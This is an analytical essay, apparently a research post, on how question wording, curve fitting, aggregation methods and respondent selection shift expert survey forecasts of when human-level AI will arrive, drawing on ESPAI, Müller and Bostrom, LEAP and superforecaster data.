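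Müller and Bostrom had to leave the "never" answers out of the mean, since "never" has no numerical value, but they could have included them in the median as later than any year. If everyone else named a year, the published 90% date of 2075 is the median of 142 answers. Including the other 28 moves the middle 14 places down the list, so the median for all respondents can't be earlier than 2075 and is probably later. For the 50% date, the middle moves by only three or four places.

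The "never" answers also seem to conflict with answers elsewhere in the questionnaire. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who meant that literally should have ticked "never" for all three probabilities, but at most two people did. Perhaps the others meant that no single method would be enough.

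At Dartmouth in 2006, 41% of voters chose "never". They were judging a harder event, but the form of the question probably mattered too. Each person had one vote and could not express a probability, so a voter who gave the event a 45% chance of ever happening could reasonably have picked "never". On Müller and Bostrom's form, the same person would have named a year for 10% and ticked "never" only for 50% and 90%.

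## How far do the question and the arithmetic move the date?

In the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts asked about half of the HLMI respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both halves read the same definition and the same no-disruption condition, but Grace and colleagues calculated a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years (2040) from the first half's answers and in 34 years (2057) from the second half's. They gave the two sets of answers equal weight to get the published date of 2047.

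The survey assigned people to the two forms at random, so apart from chance, only the form of the question can explain the difference. If two separate surveys disagreed like this, the cause could also be the respondents, the definitions or the state of AI at the time. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that answers in early rounds were sensitive to wording, and that the team has kept every version of the questions since. The survey also randomly assigned people to answer about either HLMI or full automation of labor (FAOL), but those two questions differ in several ways at once.

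### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts calls the first form "fixed-probabilities", because the survey supplies the probabilities and the respondent supplies the years. It calls the second form "fixed-years". Each participant saw only one form throughout. The periods in the fixed-years form were usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The HLMI question used a 40-year period because of a mistake in an earlier round, which the team repeated to keep the rounds consistent.

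Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers before any curve fitting:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
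| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

Respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 20 years, but those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%. If the form of the question made no difference, the second median should have been close to 50%.

The same thing happened with single occupations. Respondents asked for the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked instead for the year by which the chance would be 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

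Grace and colleagues don't explain the effect, but the numbers printed on the form may act as hints. People who see a list of 10, 20 and 40 years may infer that the event could easily take that long, while people asked for the year when the chance reaches 90% may infer that such a year exists and isn't absurdly far away. If the printed years influence people, the accidental 40 may have moved the HLMI date a little too.

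Doubling a horizon is a modest change compared with some wording effects. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from another study, which asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI. The graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

The form of the question matters for comparisons across years as well. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, and their median answer in 2012–13 was 2040. The closest match in the 2023 ESPAI is the median answer to the same form of question, which was 20 years, or 2043. Someone who uses the headline date of 2047 instead is partly comparing two forms of question. (The two surveys' different definitions of HLMI remain a problem either way.)

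### Tasks or occupations

Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the date much further, from 2047 to 2116. Every round has shown such a gap. It was more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and Portfolio reports 56 years for 2024. The researchers who run the survey still can't explain it. Read strictly, the definitions suggest that full automation of labor (FAOL), the occupation milestone, should come first, if anything, because it requires only that people could build the machines.

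The no-disruption condition is an obvious possible explanation for the gap, since only the HLMI respondents had to set disruption aside. It could produce a gap of the right size. A forecaster with a constant hazard rate and a median of 24 years would match the published HLMI date of 2047. A 1% annual risk of a permanent halt would move that median to 2052, a 2% risk to 2061, and a 2.86% risk to 2116.

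But the rest of the curve doesn't fit. With that 2.86% risk, the forecaster would still give a 28% chance by 2037, while the published FAOL curve gives only 10%. Disruption hardly moves early dates, yet the early dates differ most in the raw answers. The median date for a 10% chance is eight times as far away for FAOL as for HLMI, but for a 90% chance it is only twice as far away.

The lower bound from the discussion of competing risks makes the test more general, since it doesn't need constant hazard rates:

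P(2037) ≥ F(2037) × S(2037)

If FAOL and HLMI are the same event, the FAOL forecast puts its unconditional chance, P(2037), at 10%. Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, so F(2037), the chance assuming no disruption, must be at least 20%. S(2037), the chance of avoiding disruption until then, can therefore be no more than 50%. The condition alone can explain the gap only if respondents saw at least a 50% chance that something would halt or delay AI research by 2037, within 14 years of the survey.

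That estimate understates the chance of disruption the explanation requires, because the HLMI curve keeps rising after 2031. If the curve rises in a straight line from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, it reaches 31% in 2037, which raises the required chance of disruption to about two-thirds.

The fixed-years answers allow the same test without fitted curves. On average, respondents gave HLMI an 18.3% chance within ten years and FAOL a 6.0% chance. The condition could explain the difference only if they saw a 67% chance of disruption by 2033. For 20 years, the averages were 34.7% and 12.3%, so they would have needed to see a 65% chance of disruption by 2043.

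Few published estimates of derailment are that high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of some derailment by 2043 at 62%, close to the 65% needed for that year. But their figure includes regulation and delays caused by AI itself, which the survey's wording may not cover, and spread evenly it gives only 39% over the first ten years. War, pandemics and depression alone give 40% over the full twenty years. It would be surprising if the average AI researcher in 2023 had been so much more worried about the next decade than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who argued for a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI.

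The early part of the curve rules out the condition as the explanation, though the late dates alone would make it seem a much better one. The HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110 and the FAOL curve reaches 50% in 2116. A 38% chance of disruption over that long period would be enough to connect them, and many people would find such a risk believable.

### What the test assumes

The test treats HLMI and FAOL as a single event. If respondents thought that some occupations still could not be automated after machines could do every task, part of the gap reflects a real difference in how they viewed the two events, and the condition explains less of it.

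The comparison also depends on the assumption that the two groups would have given similar answers to the same question. This is reasonable because the groups were large and randomly chosen, and chance is unlikely to produce a gap of decades in four rounds.

The weakest assumption is that AI progress and disruption are independent. Without it, the same division shows only that respondents must have expected disruption to prevent or delay HLMI in at least half of the futures where it would otherwise have arrived by 2037, or two-thirds with the interpolated figure. If governments attacked or banned AI projects only when those projects were close to success, the overall chance of disruption by 2037 could be as low as 10%, or 21% with interpolation. Someone could hold that view, but it would mean expecting governments to notice most breakthroughs in time and stop them, which seems a lot to attribute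 to the average respondent.

Finally, the test assumes that people followed the instructions. If FAOL respondents also pictured a future without wars, even though they weren't told to, the condition explains none of the gap. Most likely, the condition accounts for some years of the gap and something else accounts for most of it.

### Other explanations for the gap

Before forecasting full automation of labor (FAOL), respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of life, physical and social science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Someone who has just named such an occupation will probably forecast FAOL by estimating the date for that occupation. This is sensible,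 because FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable, including the last.

HLMI respondents had no such prompt and may not have searched for the hardest task. Other answers in the survey support this suspicion. Participants gave a 50% chance that AI could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, and the HLMI date is only two years later, which leaves very little time for every harder task. The questions about particular jobs may therefore have made the FAOL forecasts more careful, which would mean the HLMI date is too early. But the FAOL date would be too late if those questions made respondents dwell on obstacles that general progress would remove, as they may have.

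Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". This explanation comes partly from AI Impacts' tests of its questions, in which people talked aloud as they answered. It can't account for much of the gap, though, if respondents believed their own forecasts about physical tasks. They gave a 50% chance that a machine could wire a new house in 17 years, seven years earlier than their 50% date for HLMI.

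Some respondents may have taken FAOL to require adoption, and this explanation fits the raw answers better. If employers need decades to replace their workers, even the earliest plausible date comes decades later, and the median answer for a 10% chance was 40 years. But nobody knows how many respondents misread the question this way.

In the October 2025 journal version of the survey paper, Grace and colleagues shorten their list of explanations. They keep the condition and the preceding questions, drop physical work and adoption, and add that people may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply.

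AI Impacts could test several of these explanations with the method it already uses. It could give half of the FAOL respondents the no-disruption instruction and, independently, omit the questions about particular occupations for half. With a few hundred people each, the resulting four groups would probably be large enough to detect an effect of several decades.

### From three answers to a headline year

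AI Impacts calculated its forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 from respondents' sets of three answers. No respondent gave that forecast directly. A small invented example shows how much the calculation affects the date.

An optimist gives a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 35. A sceptic gives 50, 150 and 350 years for the same probabilities. A moderate, who was asked for the probability of HLMI within fixed numbers of years, gives 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 65% within 40. The moderate's answers can't be averaged directly with the others, because they are percentages and the others are years.

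The ESPAI team solved this by turning each person's answers into a full curve. They used the gamma distribution, which has a shape parameter k and a scale parameter θ, and chose the values that minimised the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's. With k = 2, the chance of arrival within t years is:

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

With k = 2 and θ set to 8.9 years for the optimist, 18.1 for the moderate and 89 for the sceptic, the three curves come within about one percentage point of all nine answers. The team then combined the curves by taking the mean of the probabilities in each year, but they could have taken the median.

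| Years after the survey | Optimist | Moderate | Sceptic | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 11% | 1% | 14% | 11% |
| 20 | 65% | 30% | 2% | 33% | 30% |
| 34 | 89% | 56% | 6% | 50% | 56% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% | 31% | 76% | 97% |

The mean reaches 50% after about 34 years. The median follows the moderate's curve and reaches 50% after about 30 years. For a survey in 2023, the same nine answers would give a headline date of 2057 using the mean or 2053 using the median.

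The two methods differ far more on the late dates than on the early ones. The mean takes 125 years to reach 80%, because the sceptic's forecast keeps it below that level for more than a century, while the median takes 54 years. The mean reaches 20% two years before the median because of the optimist's forecast.

Now suppose the sceptic answers "never" to all three questions. The mean reaches 50% after 36 years, only two years later than before, but it can no longer rise above 67%. The median doesn't change, even though one in three experts now rejects the whole idea. Whether it should change is a matter of judgement.

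Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", and Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100 million years. This does little harm when the team averages probabilities, but it would make an average of the years useless. The mean answer for a 90% chance of FAOL is about a million years, which four "never" answers among about 390 people would produce.

The team also corrected or discarded some answers before fitting any curves. Some people wrote "2033" instead of a number of years, so the team converted it to 10. Another 196 participants gave probabilities that fell over time for at least one question. The team removed those answers because an event can't be less likely to have happened by 2043 than by 2033.

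### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reanalyzed the real 2023 answers and changed several of these choices. He pooled tasks and occupations, took the median instead of the mean, and replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass exactly through each respondent's three points. His reconstruction of the published method puts the FAOL median at 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 in the survey paper.

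| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 shows how a sceptical minority can affect the mean. The pooled curve reaches 80% in 2103, even though half its weight comes from the FAOL answers. In Adamczewski's comparisons, the median always starts below the mean and eventually overtakes it, as it does with the three invented respondents. The median therefore makes the group look more certain about the timing than the mean does.

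Changing the curves hardly changed the combined result. Most of the individual gamma fits were acceptable, and the bad ones barely affect the average, but some were terrible. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which makes the odds 777 times as high as the respondent's own. Fitting by squared error allows this because it treats the difference between 90% and nearly 100% as a small error.

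Adamczewski reports high confidence that the flexible curves are an improvement, but very low confidence that the median is, although it changes the numbers a great deal. He chose the median only for convenience, since it gives the same result whether he combines the years or the probabilities. The 2073 date therefore depends partly on a choice he barely defends, and it shouldn't replace 2047 as the correct answer.

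He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the results fall to 5.05% and 1.0%. The method fails on the ESPAI data because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can pull the combined result down to zero. Capping the extreme answers would avoid this, but the result would then depend heavily on where the analyst sets the cap.

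Pooling the task and occupation answers has the clearest justification. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, none gave only the later FAOL date, and the rest gave neither. He argues that publishing both dates has not made readers cautious and mostly lets them choose the one they like. He adds that the original team already pooled the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so it has no principled objection to pooling.

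But those two forms concern the same event under the same condition, while HLMI and FAOL differ in whether respondents should ignore disruption. Adamczewski mentions this difference in a footnote but still pools the answers with equal weight. Half the weight behind 2073 therefore comes from people who had to assume that science continues undisturbed, and half from people who did not, so the result is neither clearly conditional on that assumption nor clearly unconditional.

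Adamczewski's most useful change may be his recommendation to quote two points on the curve, 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, and to show how far the experts disagree. In his pooled results, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. For FAOL alone, the chances for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, so a single combined number for those years matches almost nobody's opinion. Some of this spread comes from differences in how the question was asked, as he acknowledges, so it overstates how much the experts disagree.

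### Small changes in method

The same data can produce different years even without a deliberate reanalysis. The 50% date for HLMI from the 2016 answers is 2061 or 2058, depending on the method. The date from the 2022 answers was originally 2059 and became 2060 after Grace and colleagues improved their code and data cleaning. For the 2016 FAOL date, the preprint of the 2023 survey gives 2138 and the journal version gives 2136.

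These differences matter to people who compare survey rounds, because the analyst's software alone can produce a change of one or two years. Such a comparison is safe only if the same method produced both dates. The differences don't matter to anyone planning for the 2050s.

### Is one form of the question more accurate?

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know whether the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities questions give better forecasts. They also warn that if apparently unimportant changes in wording move the answers this much, even a large group's average answer to either type of question may be a poor guide to the truth.

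AI Impacts also asked the same respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, which gives a third way to estimate the date. A researcher who thinks that an area has covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 17 years from the fixed-probabilities form and well below the 34 from the fixed-years form.

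That is only weak support for the earlier date. The projection ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. It also covers one area at a time, while the date for HLMI depends on the slowest area. These are opinions from the same researchers, so they can only show whether the answers are consistent, not whether they are right.

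Real outcomes exist only for narrower tasks. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts of when AI would reach particular milestones, using the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions. He judged that the experts had expected nine milestones by early 2023 and that AI had reached ten. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), was 0.21. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

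Levermore then found that making all the experts' forecasts later by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and making them sooner by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. Answering 50% to everything would have scored better than either. If the fixed-years answers about these tasks were later by a similar factor, they would probably have scored worse than the fixed-probabilities answers did.

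This is the best available evidence for preferring one form, but it isn't strong. A score of 0.21 is only a little better than 0.25. Levermore counted only milestones that AI had publicly reached, and some of his verdicts were debatable. Changing two of them moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. More importantly, people who can forecast when a machine will transcribe speech may not be especially good at forecasting when machines will do everything.

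In 2016, respondents to the fixed-years questions estimated the chance of reaching each milestone within ten years, a period that ended in 2026. In 2023 an analyst would have had to guess what they thought about the first seven years. Now anyone can compare their ten-year probabilities with what happened, and score the fixed-probabilities answers for the same tasks and date.

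## Are the same people being asked?

Suppose 100 researchers answer a survey. Thirty work on language models and each give HLMI a 60% chance by 2050, while seventy work on robots and each give it 20%. A few years later, a second survey reaches seventy language-model researchers and thirty roboticists, and opinions within each field have not changed.

| Survey | Language-model researchers | Roboticists | Average | Median |
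|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 people at 60% | 70 people at 20% | 32% | 20% |
| Second, same opinions | 70 people at 60% | 30 people at 20% | 48% | 60% |
| Second, everyone five points lower | 70 people at 55% | 30 people at 15% | 43% | 55% |

In the second row nobody has changed their mind, but newspapers would report it as growing confidence among experts. In the third row everyone has become less confident, yet the average is still 11 points higher than in the first survey.

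Most surveys of AI researchers contact new people each time, so a change in the forecast dates may partly reflect a change in who answered. Many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents attend AGI conferences, while the ESPAI contacts researchers who publish at machine-learning venues. This difference in respondents may explain some of the 21-year difference between the two surveys' dates.

### Tracing the respondents of 2016

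The most direct solution is to survey the same people again. Zhang and colleagues did this in the autumn of 2019, alongside a survey of new respondents. For the new survey, they wrote to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 524 responses (20%). Of these, 214 had no answers to the forecasting questions and 14 had unusable answers, which left 296 people, 289 of whom forecast HLMI.

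They also wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 ESPAI. Of these, 84 (24%) replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their own HLMI forecasts from three years earlier.

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents in 2016 | 2032 | 2058 | 2106 |
| New sample in 2019 | 2034 | 2060 | 2107 |
| Traced group in 2016 | 2037 | 2062 | 2105 |
| Traced group in 2019 | 2042 | 2076 | 2134 |

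(The first row has 2058, not the usual 2061, because Zhang and colleagues recalculated the old results with their own method.)

Two comparisons between rows of the table have problems. The first two rows suggest that opinion hardly changed in three years, and the last two suggest that researchers came to expect HLMI 14 years later than before.

The new sample got an easier definition of HLMI, which required only that machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The traced group again got the stricter 2016 definition, which covers every task. Only the traced group received the no-disruption instruction, according to the questionnaire.

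Of these two changes, the easier target should make the date earlier, and allowing for disruption should make it later. Suppose the new respondents agreed with the 2016 curve but also saw a 1% annual risk, from 2019 onwards, of something that would permanently end AI research. Their median would then be about 2070 instead of 2058, and the easier target would have to bring it forward by ten years to produce the published 2060. The 2016 and 2019 results could therefore be similar only because the two changes in wording happened to offset each other.

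The traced group answered the same question twice, so their results don't have this problem, but the group had only 49 people. Zhang and colleagues estimate that chance alone would produce a shift at least this large about one time in ten, so the change is not statistically significant.

The shift also comes entirely from one form of the question. Each person answered the same form in both years. The 22 people who gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years lowered them sharply:

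| Fixed-years question (22 people) | Average answer in 2016 | Average answer in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 9% | 5% |
| Chance within 20 years | 21% | 11% |
| Chance within 40 years | 42% | 25% |

This drop is larger than it looks, because "within 40 years" meant by 2056 in the first survey and by 2059 in the second. Anyone whose opinion had stayed the same should have given a slightly higher number the second time.

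The 27 people who gave years for fixed probabilities hardly changed their answers:

| Fixed-probabilities question (27 people) | Median answer in 2016 | Median answer in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |

Their median date for a 50% chance moved earlier, from 2063 to 2059. Tested separately, the fixed-years answers give a p-value of 0.026 and the fixed-probabilities answers 0.86. The usual correction for two tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, so even the fixed-years result narrowly misses significance. It seems fair to conclude that 22 people probably became more sceptical, but not that AI researchers in general did.

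The people who replied again were not quite typical of the 2016 respondents either. Only 14% of them had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. Respondents educated in Asia tend to give earlier dates, which may be why this group's 2016 forecast was 2062, while the whole 2016 sample's was 2058. But this can't explain why the group's forecast later moved from 2062 to 2076, because the same people gave both dates.

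New and returning respondents differed in a similar way on narrower milestones. The new sample expected 13 of 18 milestones earlier than the 2016 respondents had. For example, they gave a 50% chance of an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the first survey. The traced group's milestone forecasts did not move earlier, and those who answered in years moved somewhat later. The 2019 questions were about when AI would publicly achieve each milestone, not just when it would be feasible. That stricter wording could explain the traced group's later dates, but it makes the new sample's earlier dates more surprising.

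### The same panel nine months later

LEAP has a larger group of returning respondents. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked panelists how much AI would affect society by 2040, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Each panelist divided 100% among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

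The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in the mix of respondents can't have caused either rise. If the Forecasting Research Institute had asked only superforecasters in 2025 and only experts in 2026, the average would have risen by 0.56, nearly three times the experts' actual rise.

The averages don't show how individual forecasts changed. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. Among the matched experts, the share who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

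A panelist might raise the rating for 2040 because AGI now seems closer, or because they expect businesses to adopt existing systems faster, so the ratings can't be read as arrival dates for AGI. The institute gives AGI dates only for the 2026 survey, so readers can't yet tell whether any of its matched respondents have changed theirs.

The matched comparison includes only people who kept answering monthly surveys for most of a year. LEAP began with 339 experts plus superforecasters, so at least 75 of the original panelists, and probably many more, did not complete both surveys. If people who think AI is overhyped lost interest and left, the remaining panel would be more impressed by AI than the original panel. The matched comparison would still be correct for those who stayed.

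### Who receives the ESPAI and who answers it

The ESPAI recruits new respondents for every round. In 2016 and 2022 it contacted only researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and about four times as many people took part as in 2022. The HLMI date moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round, so readers might reasonably suspect that adding the new venues caused the change.

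Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the full sample and found very similar opinions where they checked. They report this in one sentence and give no separate HLMI date for the NeurIPS and ICML group, but it's still decent evidence that the extra venues didn't cause the drop.

The sample also changes as the field grows, even when the venues stay the same. The median respondent in 2023 had worked for five years in the area of AI they knew best, so about half had started there after the 2016 survey. This turnover probably doesn't change the forecast date much, because time in the field had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts.

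Where respondents had studied mattered more. Those with an undergraduate education in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019. They report that timelines were 49% shorter among people educated in Asia than among people educated in North America, but their regression uses the logarithm of the number of years, so the coefficients imply a reduction of 38% or 39%. They also warn that none of their regression results would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made.

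The 11-year difference limits how much a change in the share of respondents educated in Asia can move the combined date. When analysts average two groups' curves, the combined 50% date always falls between the groups' own dates. If nobody changed their mind, replacing a sample with no respondents educated in Asia with one made up entirely of them would move the date by 11 years, less than the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023. A more realistic increase of 20 percentage points in their share would move it by about two years. Explaining the later move from 2047 to 2042 this way would take an increase of roughly 45 points.

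Non-response could bias a single round as well as comparisons between rounds. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. In a pilot, a $50 reward had raised the response rate substantially, so they offered it to everyone. They used public information to compare a random sample of 369 people who responded with 589 who didn't.

| Group | Likelihood of responding, compared with the average |
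|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% |
| Women | 66% |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% |
| People in Asia | 84% |

Most of these differences hardly affect the HLMI date, because the groups' forecasts were similar. Asia is the exception, but the effect is small. If 40% of the people invited had been in Asia, they would have made up about 34% of respondents. Correcting for this would make the date less than a year earlier, assuming that people in Asia had also studied there.

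A more worrying possibility is that people with strong opinions about advanced AI are more likely to respond. The invitations tried to avoid attracting them by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, but they also linked to earlier rounds. Only 7.6% of respondents reported having thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. But the equivalent figure for the 85% who didn't respond is unknown, and a smaller bias could easily remain.

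The 2024 round had a lower response rate, about 10%. Portfolio reports that 19,874 invitations produced 2,052 responses, and that the team analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the published date is somewhat too late, and the error will grow as more of them stop publishing.

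### Experts and superforecasters

The widest gap between groups comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, ending on 31 October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. One question was when Nick Bostrom would believe that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median answers and how many people answered.

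| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| People answering about Bostrom | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |
| Median year for "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| People answering about "advanced AI" | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |

"Advanced AI" here means a single system that can pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. Superforecasters expected it 14 years later than experts did, although both groups had the same wording and deadline and had read each other's arguments. That gap is about as large as the drop in the ESPAI date between 2022 and 2023. A survey that switched from superforecasters to experts could therefore show a much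 earlier date even if nobody had changed their mind.

The numbers of respondents are a good reason for caution. The 46% for AI experts is the median of only five answers.

People who answer a question about AGI may also differ from those who skip it. In the months after the tournament, its organisers asked 78 superforecasters and 59 experts for the chance of AGI by 2070. The medians were 13% and 25%, lower than the 20.5% and 45.5% that the smaller groups had given for Bostrom agreeing by 2050 that AGI exists. Some of the difference comes from the definitions, because the later question required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. But if the thirty or so superforecasters who answered about Bostrom were unusually interested in AGI, some of it also comes from who answered. The published medians don't show how much each cause contributed.

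Correcting for the gap with a fixed adjustment based on the 2022 results, such as adding 14 years to every expert forecast, would have made the 2026 comparison worse. By then, LEAP's superforecasters gave a slightly earlier conditional date for AGI than its experts did. The order may have reversed because superforecasters changed their minds more, because the definition was different, or because other people had joined.

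### Public predictions

Individual predictions in books, interviews and blog posts far outnumber surveys. By 2018, AI Impacts had counted about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, including survey results, and described their quality as varied. Nobody chose these forecasters at random, so plotting their predictions by year may not show a reliable trend.

The first bias arises when people choose a career. Someone who thinks human-level AI is hopeless for the next century has less reason to work on it, so the experts on any technology tend to be people who already believed in it. Sarma and colleagues, citing AI Impacts, warn that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. Müller and Bostrom's results fit this. Of the four groups they surveyed, the AGI conference attendees, who had chosen the most ambitious part of AI, gave the earliest median date.

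A second bias arises when researchers decide whether to publish a prediction, because a book predicting human-level AI within twenty years is more appealing than one saying it probably won't arrive in the author's lifetime. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 researchers expect AI within 25 years and 600 expect it later. If a fifth of the first group and a twentieth of the second publish their predictions, the public record contains 80 early dates and 30 late ones. About 73% of the published predictions then fall within 25 years, although only 40% of the researchers expect AI that soon.

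Surveys have less of this second bias because researchers ask people who would never have volunteered a date. Surveys can't remove the first bias, because the experts still come from among people who chose the field.

If publication bias stayed constant, it would make public predictions too early but would not create a false trend. But the bias can change. If journalists started seeking out sceptics, and a fifth of the sceptics also went on the record, the share of early dates would fall from 73% to 40%. A chart of public predictions would then seem to show experts losing confidence in AI, although none had changed their mind.

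A collection that counts every statement also gives more weight to people who forecast often. Daniel Kokotajlo published or reported several different medians for AGI between January 2025 and the spring of 2026, while most researchers published none. He would count several times as much as someone who gave one forecast. His repeated forecasts are unusually useful for measuring changes of opinion, though, because each one can be compared with his earlier ones.

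## Have expert timelines become shorter?

The ESPAI's median year for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 round and 2042 in the December 2024 round. The 19-year difference understates how much opinion changed. HLMI did not arrive in the eight years between the rounds, and a researcher who learned nothing else would usually have had to give a later date in 2024 than in 2016.

### A forecast without news

Suppose a forecaster's curve is F(t) and the event has not happened by year s. The probability placed on the years before s is gone, and the new median m divides what remains in half:

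(F(m) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)) = 1/2, which gives F(m) = (1 + F(s))/2

With a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance each year that human-level AI arrives if it hasn't already, a median that is 45 years away stays 45 years away. A median of 2061 forecast in 2016 therefore becomes 2068 by 2023. Someone who always puts human-level AI twenty years away, as experts are often mocked for doing, is not necessarily inconsistent, because a constant chance of about 3.4% a year implies that answer.

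Now suppose the forecaster thought HLMI equally likely in each of the 90 years from 2016 to 2106. By 2023, 7.8% of that probability has been ruled out, so the new median is the year when the original cumulative probability reaches 53.9%, which is 2064. A forecaster who was certain in 2016 that HLMI would come between 2051 and 2071 has no reason to change the median.

The 2016 answers do not show which of the first two curves is better. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years, calculated from those answers. Equal probability for each year gives exactly 10%, and a constant hazard rate gives 13%.

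| Measure | Constant hazard, 2016 → 2023 | Equal probability, 2016 → 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2061 → 2068 | 2061 → 2064 |
| Chance by 2061 | 50% → 44% | 50% → 46% |
| Chance within 20 years | 27% → 27% | 22% → 24% |

The chance by a fixed calendar year is the easiest of these to track. For a year Y, it becomes (F(Y) − F(s))/(1 − F(s)), which depends on only two points of the old curve. The new median depends on the shape of the old curve beyond its median, where forecasters have usually given the least information. That's why the two curves in the table differ by four years in the new median but by only two percentage points in the chance by 2061.

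Even the probability of HLMI by a fixed year falls as long as HLMI doesn't arrive. In 2016, the forecaster with a constant hazard rate saw a 10% chance of HLMI by 2023 and a 50% chance by 2061. If HLMI had arrived by 2023, the chance of HLMI by 2061 would now be 100%. Because it didn't, the chance is 44%. Weighted by their 2016 probabilities of 10% and 90%, these two figures average to the original 50%. Survey teams repeat the question only if HLMI hasn't arrived, so they should expect a small fall.

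### Updating a group's curve

Applying the formula to a survey's combined curve can mislead. If an optimist has a median of 10 years and a sceptic has a median of 100, both with constant hazard rates, the average of their curves reaches 50% after 26 years. If AI still hasn't arrived ten years later, each repeats the old forecast, so a new survey again gives a median of 26 years away.

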